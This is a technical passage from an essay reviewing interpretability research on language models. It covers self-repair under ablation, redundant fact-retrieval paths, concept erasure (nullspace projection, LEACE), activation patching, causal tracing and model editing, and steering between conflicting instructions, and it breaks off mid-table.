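Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same kind of *self-repair* after removing single attention heads in several families of models. They define it as the difference between the change in the correct token's score and the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score and removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, self-repair is 0.3. Self-repair varied widely between tokens, and sometimes the model did better without the head.

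Part of this repair needs no other component to respond at all. Before the model computes its scores, layer normalisation divides the stream by a factor S that is proportional to its length. Removing a head usually makes the stream shorter, so S falls to a smaller value S′, and every remaining contribution counts for more:

change in score = (S/S′ − 1) × original score + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

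If the original score is 15, the lost direct effect is 0.5 and S/S′ = 1.02, the score changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. The model recovers more than half of the loss although no other component has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They advise against zero ablation because it can distort S the most, or suggest holding S fixed during the ablation.

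Rushing and Nanda also offer a partial explanation for backup heads. In a well-studied task, some heads copy a name to the output, and later heads do so only if the earlier ones are missing. When Rushing and Nanda gave the later heads the stream that the earlier heads normally read, the later heads began to copy names too. Perhaps the stream contains a signal that a name is still needed, and the first head able to respond copies the name and cancels the signal. This fits the idea that layers refine a shared estimate. But heads for some very basic operations, such as attending to the previous token, don't seem to have backups.

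Neighbouring layers also interact when nothing is removed. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compared the directions of layers' outputs in seven families of models. In five of them, including Llama 3, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tended to reverse part of what the previous layer had written, mostly in the first two-thirds of the network. The cosine similarity between neighbouring layers' outputs averaged about −0.2, where 0 means unrelated and −1 means exactly opposite. Layers further apart showed no such opposition.

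Patrawala and colleagues tested whether one layer was responding to another by scaling the first layer's output up or down before the next layer received it. Doubling the output strengthened the next layer's correction. When they removed the output, the next layer tended to push in the direction of the missing output instead, especially early in the network. They caution that this may be a separate form of self-repair, and that such a large change puts the model in a state it never reaches in normal use. Still, ablating one layer changes what the next layer does, so the measured effect comes from both layers.

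Self-repair also complicates the word "localised". If layer 18 alone produces a behaviour in a normal run, but layer 20 takes over when layer 18 is removed, the behaviour isn't localised in the sense used here, even though only one layer normally produces it. Ablation measures how well a network performs without a part, which can differ a lot from how much the part contributes when the network is intact. Rushing and Nanda think that this rarely misleads researchers who only want to know which components matter. A few components are far more important than the rest, and they stay near the top of the list despite partial repair. The problem is more serious for a depth profile, because its purpose is to compare the sizes of the layers' effects.

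### How many layers does one fact need?

Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that still works, instead of removing one at a time. Take the prompt "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which a model should continue with "German". Their procedure concerns only the token positions of the name:

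1. Find the endpoint. They copy the stream at the name after some layer into all the higher layers, so that no further processing of the name can take place. The endpoint is the earliest layer for which the answer is still "German".
2. Jump ahead. They feed the name's embedding directly into a later layer and fill the skipped layers with activations from a prompt about Bill Gates, for which the answer is "English". They look for the longest jump that still gives "German".
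3. Repeat from there. They take the output of the layer they jumped to, find the longest jump from it, and continue until they reach the endpoint.

In the illustration, the endpoint is layer 9. Jumping from the embedding to layer 5 makes the model answer "English", but jumping to layer 4 works. The next jump, from layer 4 to layer 8, also works.

To find an alternative path, they ran the same search without requiring it to stop at the endpoint. They used 2,000 prompts per model, all of which the model answered correctly when left intact:

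| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Main path: average endpoint | layer 4.6 | layer 8.0 |
| Main path: average steps, counting the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different, alternative path | 80% | 83% |
| Alternative path: average endpoint | layer 13.9 | layer 18.1 |
| Alternative path: average steps | 9.5 | 10.5 |

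The main paths usually needed several layers, so the model typically didn't look up the fact in a single layer. They were also confined to a small part of the network, roughly the first sixth in Llama. "Non-contiguous" describes Qwen's paths better than Llama's. In Llama, two-thirds of the main paths skipped no layers, and the average path skipped only 0.7.

The alternative paths are strong evidence of redundancy. For about a third of the prompts in each model, Hochman and colleagues could join the start of a main path to the end of an alternative one and still get the right answer. But the depth of these paths partly reflects the search, which always chooses the longest possible jump and so tends to end in late layers. When the researchers filled the skipped layers with a copy of the name's stream instead of the activations for Bill Gates, the alternative paths ended about three or four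 layers later, with nearly the same number of steps.

The experiment shows what the layers can do when someone reroutes the stream, but not whether a model ever uses the alternative paths in a normal run. The results would look the same whether those paths were an unused backup or a second route in constant use.

### Counting the components that matter

Removing components one at a time can still show how unequal they are. Griffiths and Musolesi (2026), in *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models*, studied how models identify who did what to whom. They trained four small models on Wikipedia text and added OpenAI's older GPT-2 in two sizes. The models had to answer questions like "Who took a walk?" by marking words in a sentence, and F1 scored the overlap with the correct words. Griffiths and Musolesi zero-ablated each attention and MLP block separately. They then counted how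 many blocks it took to account for 80 per cent of the total effect on questions about the *agent*, the one who performs the action:

| Model | Blocks in total | Blocks for 80% of the effect | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 million parameters | 4 | 2.3 | 58% |
| 3.2 million | 8 | 4.7 | 58% |
| 18.9 million | 12 | 6.3 | 53% |
| 57 million | 16 | 7.3 | 46% |
| GPT-2 Small | 24 | 11.3 | 47% |
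| GPT-2 Medium | 48 | 21.3 | 44% |

Griffiths and Musolesi conclude that the work becomes more distributed as models grow. Larger models do need more blocks to reach 80 per cent of the effect, but those blocks are a smaller share of the total. If all blocks mattered equally, it would take 80 per cent of them to reach 80 per cent of the effect, which is 3.2 blocks in the smallest model and 38.4 in GPT-2 Medium. The larger models are further from this even split than the smaller ones, so proportionally more of their blocks hardly matter to the task. Some of those may be backups, since two blocks that can replace each other would both score close to zero.

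They also removed the individual neurons that responded most strongly to agents. This lowered F1 on agent questions by 9.4 points in GPT-2 Small but by only 0.8 in GPT-2 Medium. In Pythia, another family of models, F1 fell by 8.3 points at 70 million parameters and rose by 0.5 at 410 million. Removing random neurons had almost no effect in either family. The neurons in the larger models still responded to agents, so either those models could identify agents in other ways or the neurons' response contributed little to the answer.

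Removing these neurons from the largest model they had trained themselves raised F1 by 14.4 points. I would not read much into this figure. It comes from a single run with very low scores, and they fine-tuned the model after removing the neurons, so it could have learned the task in some other way.

Probes on saved copies of the four models showed that information about roles appeared early in training. F1 mostly levelled off within 10 to 20 epochs, although the largest model was still improving at epoch 131. At the end of training, the best layer was the last one in both the 18.9-million-parameter model (layer 5, counting from 0) and the largest model (layer 7). But in GPT-2 Medium the best layer was 71 per cent of the way up, and in the three Pythia models it was between 17 and 42 per cent.

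### What the late layers contribute

In McGrath and colleagues' model, removing an early layer had a large total effect but almost no direct one, because its output mattered mainly through its effect on later layers. The last few layers had only direct effects. Csordás, Manning and Potts likewise concluded that the second half of the network mostly refines the prediction of the current token. Patrawala and colleagues also cite a 2024 study by Lad and colleagues, which found that language models can tolerate having their layers swapped.

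For a constraint such as formality, a late layer may therefore help to choose between "regards" and "cheers" without helping to process the request. No attention head receives the last layer's output, so that layer can affect the rest of the note only through the token it helps to choose. Results from removing late layers are easier to interpret in one respect, because few layers remain that could compensate, although normalisation still can.

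### Erasing a property and keeping the layer

Removing a layer removes everything it does. A more precise test keeps the layer and erases one property from the stream. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced *iterative nullspace projection*, the algorithm behind Rocchetti and Ferrara's erasure experiment. For formality, it works like this:

1. Train a linear probe to separate formal notes from informal ones. Its weights define a direction w, scaled to length 1.
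2. Remove that direction from every vector x, which makes the probe's score the same for all notes:

   x′ = x − (w · x)w

3. Train a new probe on the changed vectors. It often finds another direction that still separates the notes to some extent, so remove that one too.
4. Repeat until a new probe does no better than always guessing the more common label.

A probe's *nullspace* is the set of vectors that its weights map to zero. Each round projects the data onto this nullspace. With more than two labels, a round can remove several directions at once.

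Ravfogel and colleagues tested this on vectors for words associated with men or women. At first, a linear classifier could separate the two groups perfectly. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3 per cent, but a small neural network could still separate them with 85.0 per cent accuracy. "Erased" here means only that a linear classifier can no longer find the property. A language model's layers are nonlinear, so they may still be able to use it.

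*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) used this method to test whether BERT depends on a property. It erased the property from the final layer's output and measured how well the model still predicted words.

Elazar and colleagues added two controls. One removes the same number of random directions. The other gives the model the correct labels for the erased property and retrains its output step. If performance recovers, the erasure probably removed little else. The intact model was right about 94 per cent of the time, because in this version of the test it could see the word it had to predict:

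| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relations | 738 | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, detailed | 585 | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, broad | 264 | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Names (person, place and so on) | 133 | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
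| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Probes identified phrase boundaries more accurately than always guessing the more common label, which would have been right about 59 per cent of the time. Erasing the boundaries did not lower the model's accuracy when it could see the word, but when Elazar and colleagues hid the word, erasing the ends of phrases lowered accuracy slightly, from 57.7 to 56.2 per cent. Across the six properties, they found no correlation between probe accuracy and the effect of erasure (p = 0.87). Six properties are too few to rule out a relationship, because even a rank correlation of 0.8 would not reach the usual threshold for significance. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that a property can be readable without being used, at least at the last step before the output.

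The large effects at the top of the table are less convincing. BERT's stream has 768 dimensions, so removing 738 directions leaves only 30, and removing random directions was nearly as harmful.

### A smaller cut

Much of that damage is avoidable. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) proposes *mean projection*, which for two labels removes only the direction between their average vectors. *LEACE* (least-squares concept erasure, 2023) shows why removing one direction can be enough. Suppose formal and informal notes have the same average vector. A linear score then has the same average for both groups, and for the loss functions normally used to train probes, no linear probe can do better than always making the same prediction. Conversely, if no linear probe can do better, the average vectors must be equal.

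So it is enough to make the averages equal. With two labels, let d be the difference between their average vectors and m the average of all the vectors. Then

x′ = x − [w · (x − m)]d, with w scaled so that w · d = 1

makes them equal for any such w. Mean projection uses a w that points along d (its formula differs from this one only by a constant shift). LEACE takes into account how the vectors vary. It rescales the data so that all directions have the same variance, removes the direction linked to the label, and reverses the rescaling. This gives the smallest average squared change to the vectors that makes the averages equal.

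The guarantee is limited because, as *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out, a linear score can still rank the groups better than chance when their averages are equal. Suppose, for example, that every formal note scores 0, while three-quarters of the informal notes score −1 and the rest score 3. Both averages are 0, but a formal note outscores an informal one 75 per cent of the time. A probe trained in the usual way would learn nothing from this score, but a later layer of the network might still be able to use it.

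Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated three of the BERT experiments with all three methods. These are the word accuracies after erasure, with the accuracy after an equal amount of random removal in brackets:

| Property | Nullspace projection | Mean projection | LEACE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relations | 8.7% (4.7%) | 79.5% (94.0%) | 86.8% (93.7%) |
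| Part of speech, detailed | 14.6% (4.9%) | 65.4% (93.9%) | 71.0% (94.0%) |
| Part of speech, broad | 73.0% (90.2%) | 86.9% (94.1%) | 90.2% (94.0%) |

With nullspace projection, removing random directions did more damage than erasing the property in two of the three cases, so those results are no evidence that BERT uses either property. Nullspace projection removed up to 779 directions, while mean projection and LEACE removed at most 45. With these two methods, erasing the property always did more damage than removing random directions.

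The choice of method changes which property seems most important. With nullspace projection, erasing grammatical relations lowers accuracy the most, by 85 points. With LEACE, it lowers accuracy by only 7 points, while erasing detailed parts of speech lowers it by 23. A study of constraints that used nullspace projection to compare the effects of erasing formality and topic could rank them wrongly in the same way, especially if one took many more rounds to erase.

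### When later layers rebuild the property

Another problem with erasing a property from a middle layer is that later layers may restore it. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by erasing broad parts of speech at one layer of BERT and training new probes on the later ones. When the word was visible, erasing the property at any of the first seven layers lowered the later probes' accuracy by only 6 to 13 points, while erasing it at higher layers lowered their accuracy by 17 to 46 points.

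When they hid the word, the pattern reversed, and later layers restored less of the erased information if the erasure came early. This is probably because a visible word largely determines its own part of speech. As long as the residual stream still identifies the word "house", later layers can work out again that it is a noun. When the word is hidden, they have to infer its part of speech from the context. Information can also return from other positions through attention, or from nonlinear traces that the erasure did not remove.

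Later layers can rebuild an erased property, which affects any depth profile made by erasing it at one layer after another. When Elazar and colleagues made such a profile for word prediction with the word visible, erasing broad parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11 of 12, 41 points more than random removal, even though probes could read the property at every layer. They take this as evidence that the upper layers are the ones that use the property, contrary to the order that Tenney and colleagues had proposed. But the damage could also peak at layer 11 because only one layer is left to rebuild the property. With the word hidden, erasure did the most damage around layer 3, as early erasure was hard to undo in that setting, and at layer 12, which has no layer after it. In both settings, the profile may largely show where the network can't recover from an erasure, which isn't necessarily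 where it uses the property.

One way to stop later layers from rebuilding an erased property is to erase it at every layer, which *LEACE* calls *concept scrubbing*. The method fits an eraser to the first layer, applies it, runs the changed activations through the next layer, fits another eraser to the result, and continues to the last layer. This is a better test of whether the network needs the property, but it can't show at which depth the network needs it.

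Starting the scrubbing at different layers could recover some of that information. Suppose that scrubbing formality from layer 10 upwards stops a model from writing formally, but scrubbing it from layer 20 upwards makes no difference. The model would rely on linearly readable information about formality somewhere between layers 10 and 19, and by layer 20 it would have turned that information into something else, such as a preference for particular words. Each run would need a control that removes the same number of random directions from the same layers, because scrubbing more layers does more general damage.

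## Inserting activations: patching and steering

Removal tests whether a network needs a part, so removing one layer at a time can miss a behaviour that has a backup, as in the earlier example where layers 10 and 20 can each write a signal for "house". Inserting a signal avoids this problem because it tests whether a part's output is *sufficient* to produce the behaviour. If a researcher copies layer 10's output from a run that requires "house" into a run that doesn't, the model should write "house", and the same should happen with layer 20's output.

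Insertion can miss contributions that removal detects. If the model writes "house" only when two layers both signal for it, removing either layer prevents it, but inserting the output of only one has no effect. A failed insertion can also mean that later layers corrected the inserted signal, much as they compensate for a missing signal.

### How activation patching works

Activation patching needs two prompts that differ only in the constraint being studied. The *source* prompt might be "Write a formal note" and the *base* prompt "Write a casual note". The prompts should have the same number of tokens so that their positions line up.

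1. Run the source prompt and save the residual stream at one layer, at the chosen token positions.
2. Run the base prompt up to the same layer.
3. Replace the base prompt's vectors at those positions with the saved ones, and leave all the other positions alone.
4. Let the remaining layers run as usual, and check which prompt's answer the model gives.

Pola and Balasubramanian summarise the results as a *flip rate*:

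flip rate at layer l = pairs for which the patched run gives the source prompt's answer / all pairs

Like accuracy, this records only which answer wins, so the margin between the two answers' scores is more sensitive.

Copying the whole stream brings along everything that the layers so far have written. In this respect patching resembles probing, since both measure a running total. (To test one layer's contribution, one copies only the output of its attention or MLP block.) But patching can separate networks that look identical to a probe. Take the three invented networks again, and suppose that they now handle a request for a formal or an informal note. A researcher copies the stream at the last token from the formal run into the informal run. The later layers still respond to the informal request. This is how often the result is formal:

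| Patch after layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Network A (every layer adds a little) | 4% | 12% | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 96% | 99% |
| Network B (one layer settles each note) | 24% | 46% | 64% | 78% | 87% | 94% | 97% | 99% |
| Network C (layer 1 writes, the rest clean up) | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% | 99% |

In network A, each layer after the patch counteracts it by 0.3 units, so the flip rate is Φ(0.3 × l − 0.3 × (8 − l)), and the patch usually causes a flip only if more than half of the layers contributed to the copied signal. In network C, the later layers only remove noise, so they don't counteract the patch. In network B, the patch works for the notes that the layers up to that point have settled, assuming that both prompts in a pair settle at the same layer. The flip rates of networks A and C, which are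 the hardest to tell apart with a probe, differ most for a patch after the first layer.

### Where the instruction stops mattering

Pola and Balasubramanian applied patching to three simple tasks: looking up a value in a short list, naming the person who wanted to go to a certain place, and giving the first or last letter of a word. In an example of the lookup task, one prompt has a list containing "glyph: sigma" and "fruit: orange", and asks for the field "glyph". The other prompt is identical except that it asks for "fruit". They tested Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters.

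When they patched the keyword ("glyph" or "fruit"), the flip rate was high from the earliest layers up to a certain depth, then fell towards zero. They call this depth the *onset* of instruction following and locate it by fitting a two-level step function to the curve. The depth varied between tasks and models, but the drop appeared in all of them.

The high flip rate at the start is expected from the design, because the prompts differ only in the keyword and replacing it before any layer has run amounts to giving the model the other prompt. The drop shows that attention has copied the keyword's information to other positions, so changing the keyword's own vector now has little effect. The onset therefore marks the depth at which the information has left the instruction tokens. The curve doesn't show how many layers the network then takes to process that information.

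Even the copying could be gradual. Imagine that layers 9 to 15 each copy an equal share of the keyword's signal to the last token, and that the model answers with whichever field has the larger total:

| Patch after layer | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 15 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shares copied for "fruit" (source) | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Shares copied for "glyph" (base) | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
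| Answer | orange | orange | orange | orange | sigma | sigma | sigma | sigma |

The flip rate drops from 100 per cent to zero between layers 11 and 12, even though seven layers share the copying equally and the difference between the two totals falls steadily from 7 to −7. An onset can therefore be sharp even when the work before and after it is gradual.

Pola and Balasubramanian also chained two tasks together, for example asking for the first letter of the value in a chosen field. The onset stayed at about the same depth. They infer that the model has already formed a plan for the whole task by then. A simpler explanation is that only the first step needs the keyword. Once the model has used "color" to find "indigo", it can work out the "i" from "indigo" alone, so the second step could take many extra layers without moving the onset.

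As a control, they patched words from the list, which are the same in both prompts, and found no flips at any layer. The patch couldn't have caused any, because in their example prompts the list comes before the instruction. Its activations therefore can't depend on the keyword, and the patch replaced each vector with an identical one. Patching the words between the keyword and the answer, such as "Final answer only: one word", would be more useful. These are also the same in both prompts, but they come after the keyword and could carry information about it.

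Patching the last prompt token gave roughly the opposite curve in the 8-billion-parameter model. The flip rate was near zero before the onset and rose shortly after it, but peaked lower than it had for the keyword. Pola and Balasubramanian take this to mean that the instruction has a weaker, more compressed influence there. The timing fits a transfer from the keyword to the last token. The weakness is harder to explain. The model computes its first output token from the vector at this position, so copying that vector after the final layer should reproduce the source prompt's answer every time. The lower peak may therefore reflect where in each layer they made the replacement or how they scored the answers.

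All of these answers are one word long. When a model writes a whole note, it can attend to the word "formal" again at every new token, so the onset measured at the first word is weak evidence for the onset at the fiftieth.

### Which token as well as which layer

At a layer just past the onset, then, patching the keyword does almost nothing, while patching the last token begins to work. Using probes, Waldis and colleagues found a related contrast. They used yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text is grammatical, contains a stereotype or fits common knowledge. They probed Llama 3.1, OLMo 2 and Qwen2.5 models for the right answer, both at the text and at the model's answer. They put the instruction before the text, put it after the text, or replaced it with four worked examples.

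| | Tokens of the text | Tokens of the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer where the information peaks | about 15 | about 17 |
| Largest spread between the three prompts | ±0.7 points | ±2.2 points |
| Rank correlation with the model's accuracy | −0.15 | 0.62 |

The information at the text's tokens hardly depended on the prompt and didn't predict how well the model would do. At the answer's tokens, it varied with the prompt and tracked the model's behaviour.

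Part of the 0.62 may arise because a probe at the answer can detect whether the model chose "yes" or "no". Such a probe would be right exactly as often as the model, so its accuracy would automatically track the model's. Consistent with this, they also found that the probe at the answer's tokens agreed with the model's answers most in the early layers, where the stream still consists largely of the token itself, and less in later layers.

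Their interventions don't depend on a probe. Waldis and colleagues blocked attention to the instruction, first only from the tokens of the text and then from every later token:

| Change, in percentage points | Text can't attend to the instruction | Nothing later can |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model's accuracy | −4.0 | −58.0 |
| Probe accuracy at the text | −0.8 | −0.8 |
| Probe accuracy at the answer | not stated | −3.0 |

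They conclude that instructions mainly shape how a model uses what it has read, and hardly affect how it reads. The first column is good evidence for this, because the model judged a text almost as well when none of the text's tokens could attend to the question. The three prompts also support it, because average accuracy was about 63 per cent when the instruction came after the text, where the text's tokens can't attend to it, and 66 per cent when the instruction came first.

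The 58-point drop leaves an accuracy of about 8 per cent, well below the roughly 50 per cent expected from guessing "yes" or "no". The models had probably stopped giving either answer, because the instruction to use those words was now invisible. Waldis and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this loss of format from a loss of task information, and treat the 58 points as an upper bound.

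They also compared models before and after instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to do as it is asked. At the text tokens, the two had very similar curves that peaked at the same layer, but at the answer tokens, the tuned models had considerably more information. Larger models showed a milder version of this pattern. From the smallest Qwen2.5 model to the largest, information grew by 46 per cent at the answer and by 30 per cent at the text. Again, any probe that reads the answer would score higher on models that answer correctly more often. This problem doesn't affect the similarity at the text, which suggests that tuning left how the model processes its input largely unchanged.

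For a request such as "reply formally to this email", we would then expect little sign of formality at the email's tokens and much more where the reply begins. A depth profile averaged over all tokens would blend these two positions.

### Locating a fact and changing it

Patching has its longest record in research on facts, which includes a dispute that matters for constraints as well. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, asked where a model keeps a fact such as the Space Needle being in Seattle. Their method, *causal tracing*, uses three runs of the same prompt:

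1. In the clean run, the model reads the prompt normally and predicts "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, random noise added to the embeddings of "Space Needle" usually makes the model lose the answer.
3. In the restored run, the noise is still there, but one vector, at one token and one layer, gets its clean value back.

indirect effect = P("Seattle") in the restored run − P("Seattle") in the corrupted run

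Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the single vector at the last token of the name after layer 15 recovered 8.7 of those points. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6. They concluded that MLP blocks in the middle layers retrieve the fact at the last token of the name, and that attention in higher layers carries it to the end of the prompt.

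They then tested this by rewriting facts. Their editing method, ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), treats one weight matrix in an MLP block as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. The key k is the vector that the block produces internally at the end of "Space Needle". ROME searches for an output that makes the model say "Paris", then changes the matrix so that k leads to that output:

new W = W + Λ(C⁻¹k)ᵀ

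Λ is proportional to the gap between the desired output and the current one. C describes which keys occur in ordinary text, and including it limits damage to other memories. On average, edits carried over best to rephrased questions when they targeted the last token of the name and a middle layer, peaking at layer 18. This result seemed to confirm the tracing.

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing fact by fact instead of on average. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J, a 28-layer model with 6 billion parameters. Many facts appeared to lie outside the early-to-middle layers that editors usually change, for instance in layers 16 to 20. If tracing shows where to edit, an edit at layer 6 should work best for facts with a strong tracing effect there. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success at layer 6 was −0.13, and at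 most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Those percentages partly reflect how well ROME's edits worked. They achieved over 96 per cent of the possible improvement at every layer tested except the last, so there was little variation left for tracing to explain. But the pattern held with other editing methods and other measures of success. On average over all the experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5 per cent of the variance. That left much more for tracing to explain, but it still added at most 3.2 percentage points.

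Hase and colleagues argue that causal tracing answers a different question from editing, not that it is wrong. Tracing is used to find which activations carry a fact during a normal run, while editing tests where a change can alter the answer. Every layer adds to the same stream, so an edit at layer 6 may override what layers 16 to 20 contribute. In their words, "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any of the middle MLP blocks could store a given fact equally well. If so, edits should succeed at many layers, whichever one holds the fact.

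To bring the two questions closer together, Hase and colleagues tried four other kinds of edit, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing helped most when the edit, like tracing, made the model give the right answer despite a noisy name. Even then, it explained only about 3 per cent of the variance beyond what the choice of layer explained. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024), which studies a non-transformer language model, cites their result as a reason to test edits at many layers directly.

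Causal tracing can also distort a depth profile by making a localised effect look partly distributed across layers. A single MLP output often has too small an effect to measure, so researchers restore several neighbouring layers together. Hase and colleagues restore five by default. If only layer 15 mattered, every window centred on layers 13 to 17 would include it, so the curve would show a plateau five layers wide.

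### Edits that work in the wrong place

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, went further by asking how well the best possible edit at each location would work. They studied Alpaca-7B, an early chat model with 1,024 attention heads, using questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions. An existing method picks the 16 heads whose outputs best allow a probe to distinguish true answers from false ones, then shifts those outputs towards the average for true answers. This worked much better than applying the same kind of shift to 16 random heads (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which seems to show that the choice of heads matters.

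The chosen heads' advantage over random ones largely disappeared when Wang and Veitch trained the best possible edit for each set of heads. Random sets often did as well as the chosen ones, and about as well as an edit that could use every head. When they tried 24 random heads one at a time, five were sufficient alone, and none of the five had high probe accuracy. The random heads had done badly at first because the method computed a poor edit for them.

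Their edits are only partly local, because each one writes through the selected head but its strength depends on the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit that read only from its own head might have separated the locations better. Even so, several unrelated heads can each produce the behaviour, so a successful edit at one of them can't show that the behaviour is located there. Likewise, if changing layer 12 makes a model write formally, changing layer 9 or 17 might do so too, and only a comparison across layers would reveal this.

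### Steering

Patching replaces a vector with one from another run. *Steering* adds the same vector in every run, whatever the prompt. The simplest way to get a steering vector is to take the *difference in means*. For formality at one layer, this is

v = average of h over formal examples − average of h over informal examples

h′ = h + αv

where α sets the strength. The researcher adds αv at the chosen layer for each token the model generates. Mean projection, one of the erasure methods, removes the direction of v, and steering pushes along it instead. Researchers have used steering to influence required words, length, format and register.

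A steering vector added at layer 12 stays in the residual stream, where all later layers can use it. Success at layer 12 therefore shows that some later part of the network uses the direction, but layer 12 may play no part in producing it. Steering success can also peak in the middle layers for reasons unrelated to where the network computes formality. For example, it can fall in the late layers because few layers remain to act on the vector.

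A probe's weights give another candidate for v, but the direction that best separates two groups can work poorly for steering. Suppose that formal and informal prompts differ by 2 on one number in the stream, which has a standard deviation of 2 within each group, and by only 0.2 on a second number, which has a standard deviation of 0.05. Using the first number alone, we can classify 69 per cent of prompts correctly, compared with 98 per cent using the second. One common kind of probe divides each difference by the variance, which gives 0.5 for the first number and 80 for the second, so its direction points almost entirely along the second. If later layers respond mainly to the first number, pushing along this direction will hardly affect the tone. Even a push of length 1 moves the second number by 20 standard deviations, far outside its normal range.

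### Steering between conflicting instructions

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) found this gap between reading and steering in practice. Developers can give a chat model standing instructions in a *system prompt*, which the user's message may contradict. The study tests 41 such conflicts, for example between JSON and plain English or between formal and casual tone, and uses programs to check which instruction the model followed. Llama 3.1 8B almost always followed these instructions when there was no conflict, but when there was one, it followed the system prompt only 10 per cent of the time.

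The researchers trained three kinds of probe on the last token of the prompt to predict which side would win. The best accuracies were 81 per cent for the difference in means, 92 per cent for logistic regression (the usual linear probe) and 97 per cent for the variance-scaled probe described above. A classifier given only the type of conflict and the phrasing of the prompts reached 80 per cent, so the difference in means improved on it by only 1 point, while the scaled probe improved on it by 17. The three probes' directions were far from parallel, with average cosine similarities between 0.02 and 0.30.

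For steering, they used four of the conflicts: JSON or plain text, bulleted or numbered lists, past or present tense, and opening with "Hello" or "Greetings". They added each direction at layer 12 and excluded broken output from the count:

| Direction added at layer 12 | Follows the system prompt |
| --- | --- |
| None | 0.132 |
| Probe for a single conflict (α = 5) | 0.11 to 0.26 |
| Average of the four single-conflict probes (α = 5) | 0.395 |
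| The same average (α = 7) | 0.530 |
| Variance-scaled direction, the most separable | 0.156 |

The most separable direction barely helped and caused refusals and repetition. The average of the four probes worked far better than any one of them, perhaps because averaging cancels what is specific to each conflict. The comparison didn't include the difference in means, so it's unclear whether that simpler vector would have worked as well.

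Balp-Straffon and colleagues tested each conflict in both arrangements, swapping which instruction came from the system prompt. If the successful direction means "obey the system prompt", it should work in both. It did for the two kinds of list and for the opening word, where compliance exceeded 0.65 in either arrangement. For the other two conflicts, it worked in only one. With JSON, compliance reached 0.85 when the system prompt asked for plain English but stayed near zero when it asked for JSON. In those two conflicts, the direction may simply favour a certain kind of text.

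The score of 0.530 also needs careful interpretation. Excluding broken output is sensible, since 98.3 per cent of the answers in one setting were repetitive loops. But six of the eight arrangements scored above 0.65, four of them between 0.67 and 0.97, so an equal average over all eight would be at least 0.59 even if the other two scored zero. The pooled score is lower, so the quality filter must have removed more answers from the arrangements where steering worked. Some apparent successes were also spurious. For example, the program counted one answer as present tense although it had avoided the past tense by switching to the future ("You will not be able to").

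The study shows that a direction at layer 12 can influence which instruction the model follows. It tested that direction only on the conflicts used for the probes, in one model, so we don't know whether the same direction would work on the other 37.

### A constraint that a model represents but may not use

In *LLMs Know the Constraint But Do Not Use It*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2026) studied unstated constraints. A typical question is whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash. The short distance suggests walking, but the car has to be there. Such constraints affect which answer is sensible rather than how it is worded, but they raise the same question of whether the model uses information that a probe can read.

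The study has 100 such scenarios, each in several versions. In one, the hidden constraint applies. In another, a small change removes it. A third adds a sentence that states it outright. Linear probes on the last token of the prompt could tell the first version from the second with 94.5 per cent accuracy in Qwen3-14B and 88.0 per cent in GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI. Li and colleagues then copied the whole vector at that token from the version that states the constraint, using the layer where each probe did best. They measured how far this moved the model's preference for the right answer, in *nats*, which are units of natural logarithm:

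| | Qwen3-14B | GPT-OSS-20B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Layer patched | 27 of 40 | 20 of 24 |
| Preference before the patch, constraint applies | +1.40 | +0.49 |
| Change when the constraint applies | +6.38 | −0.07 |
| Change when the constraint is removed | −0.84 | +0.03 |

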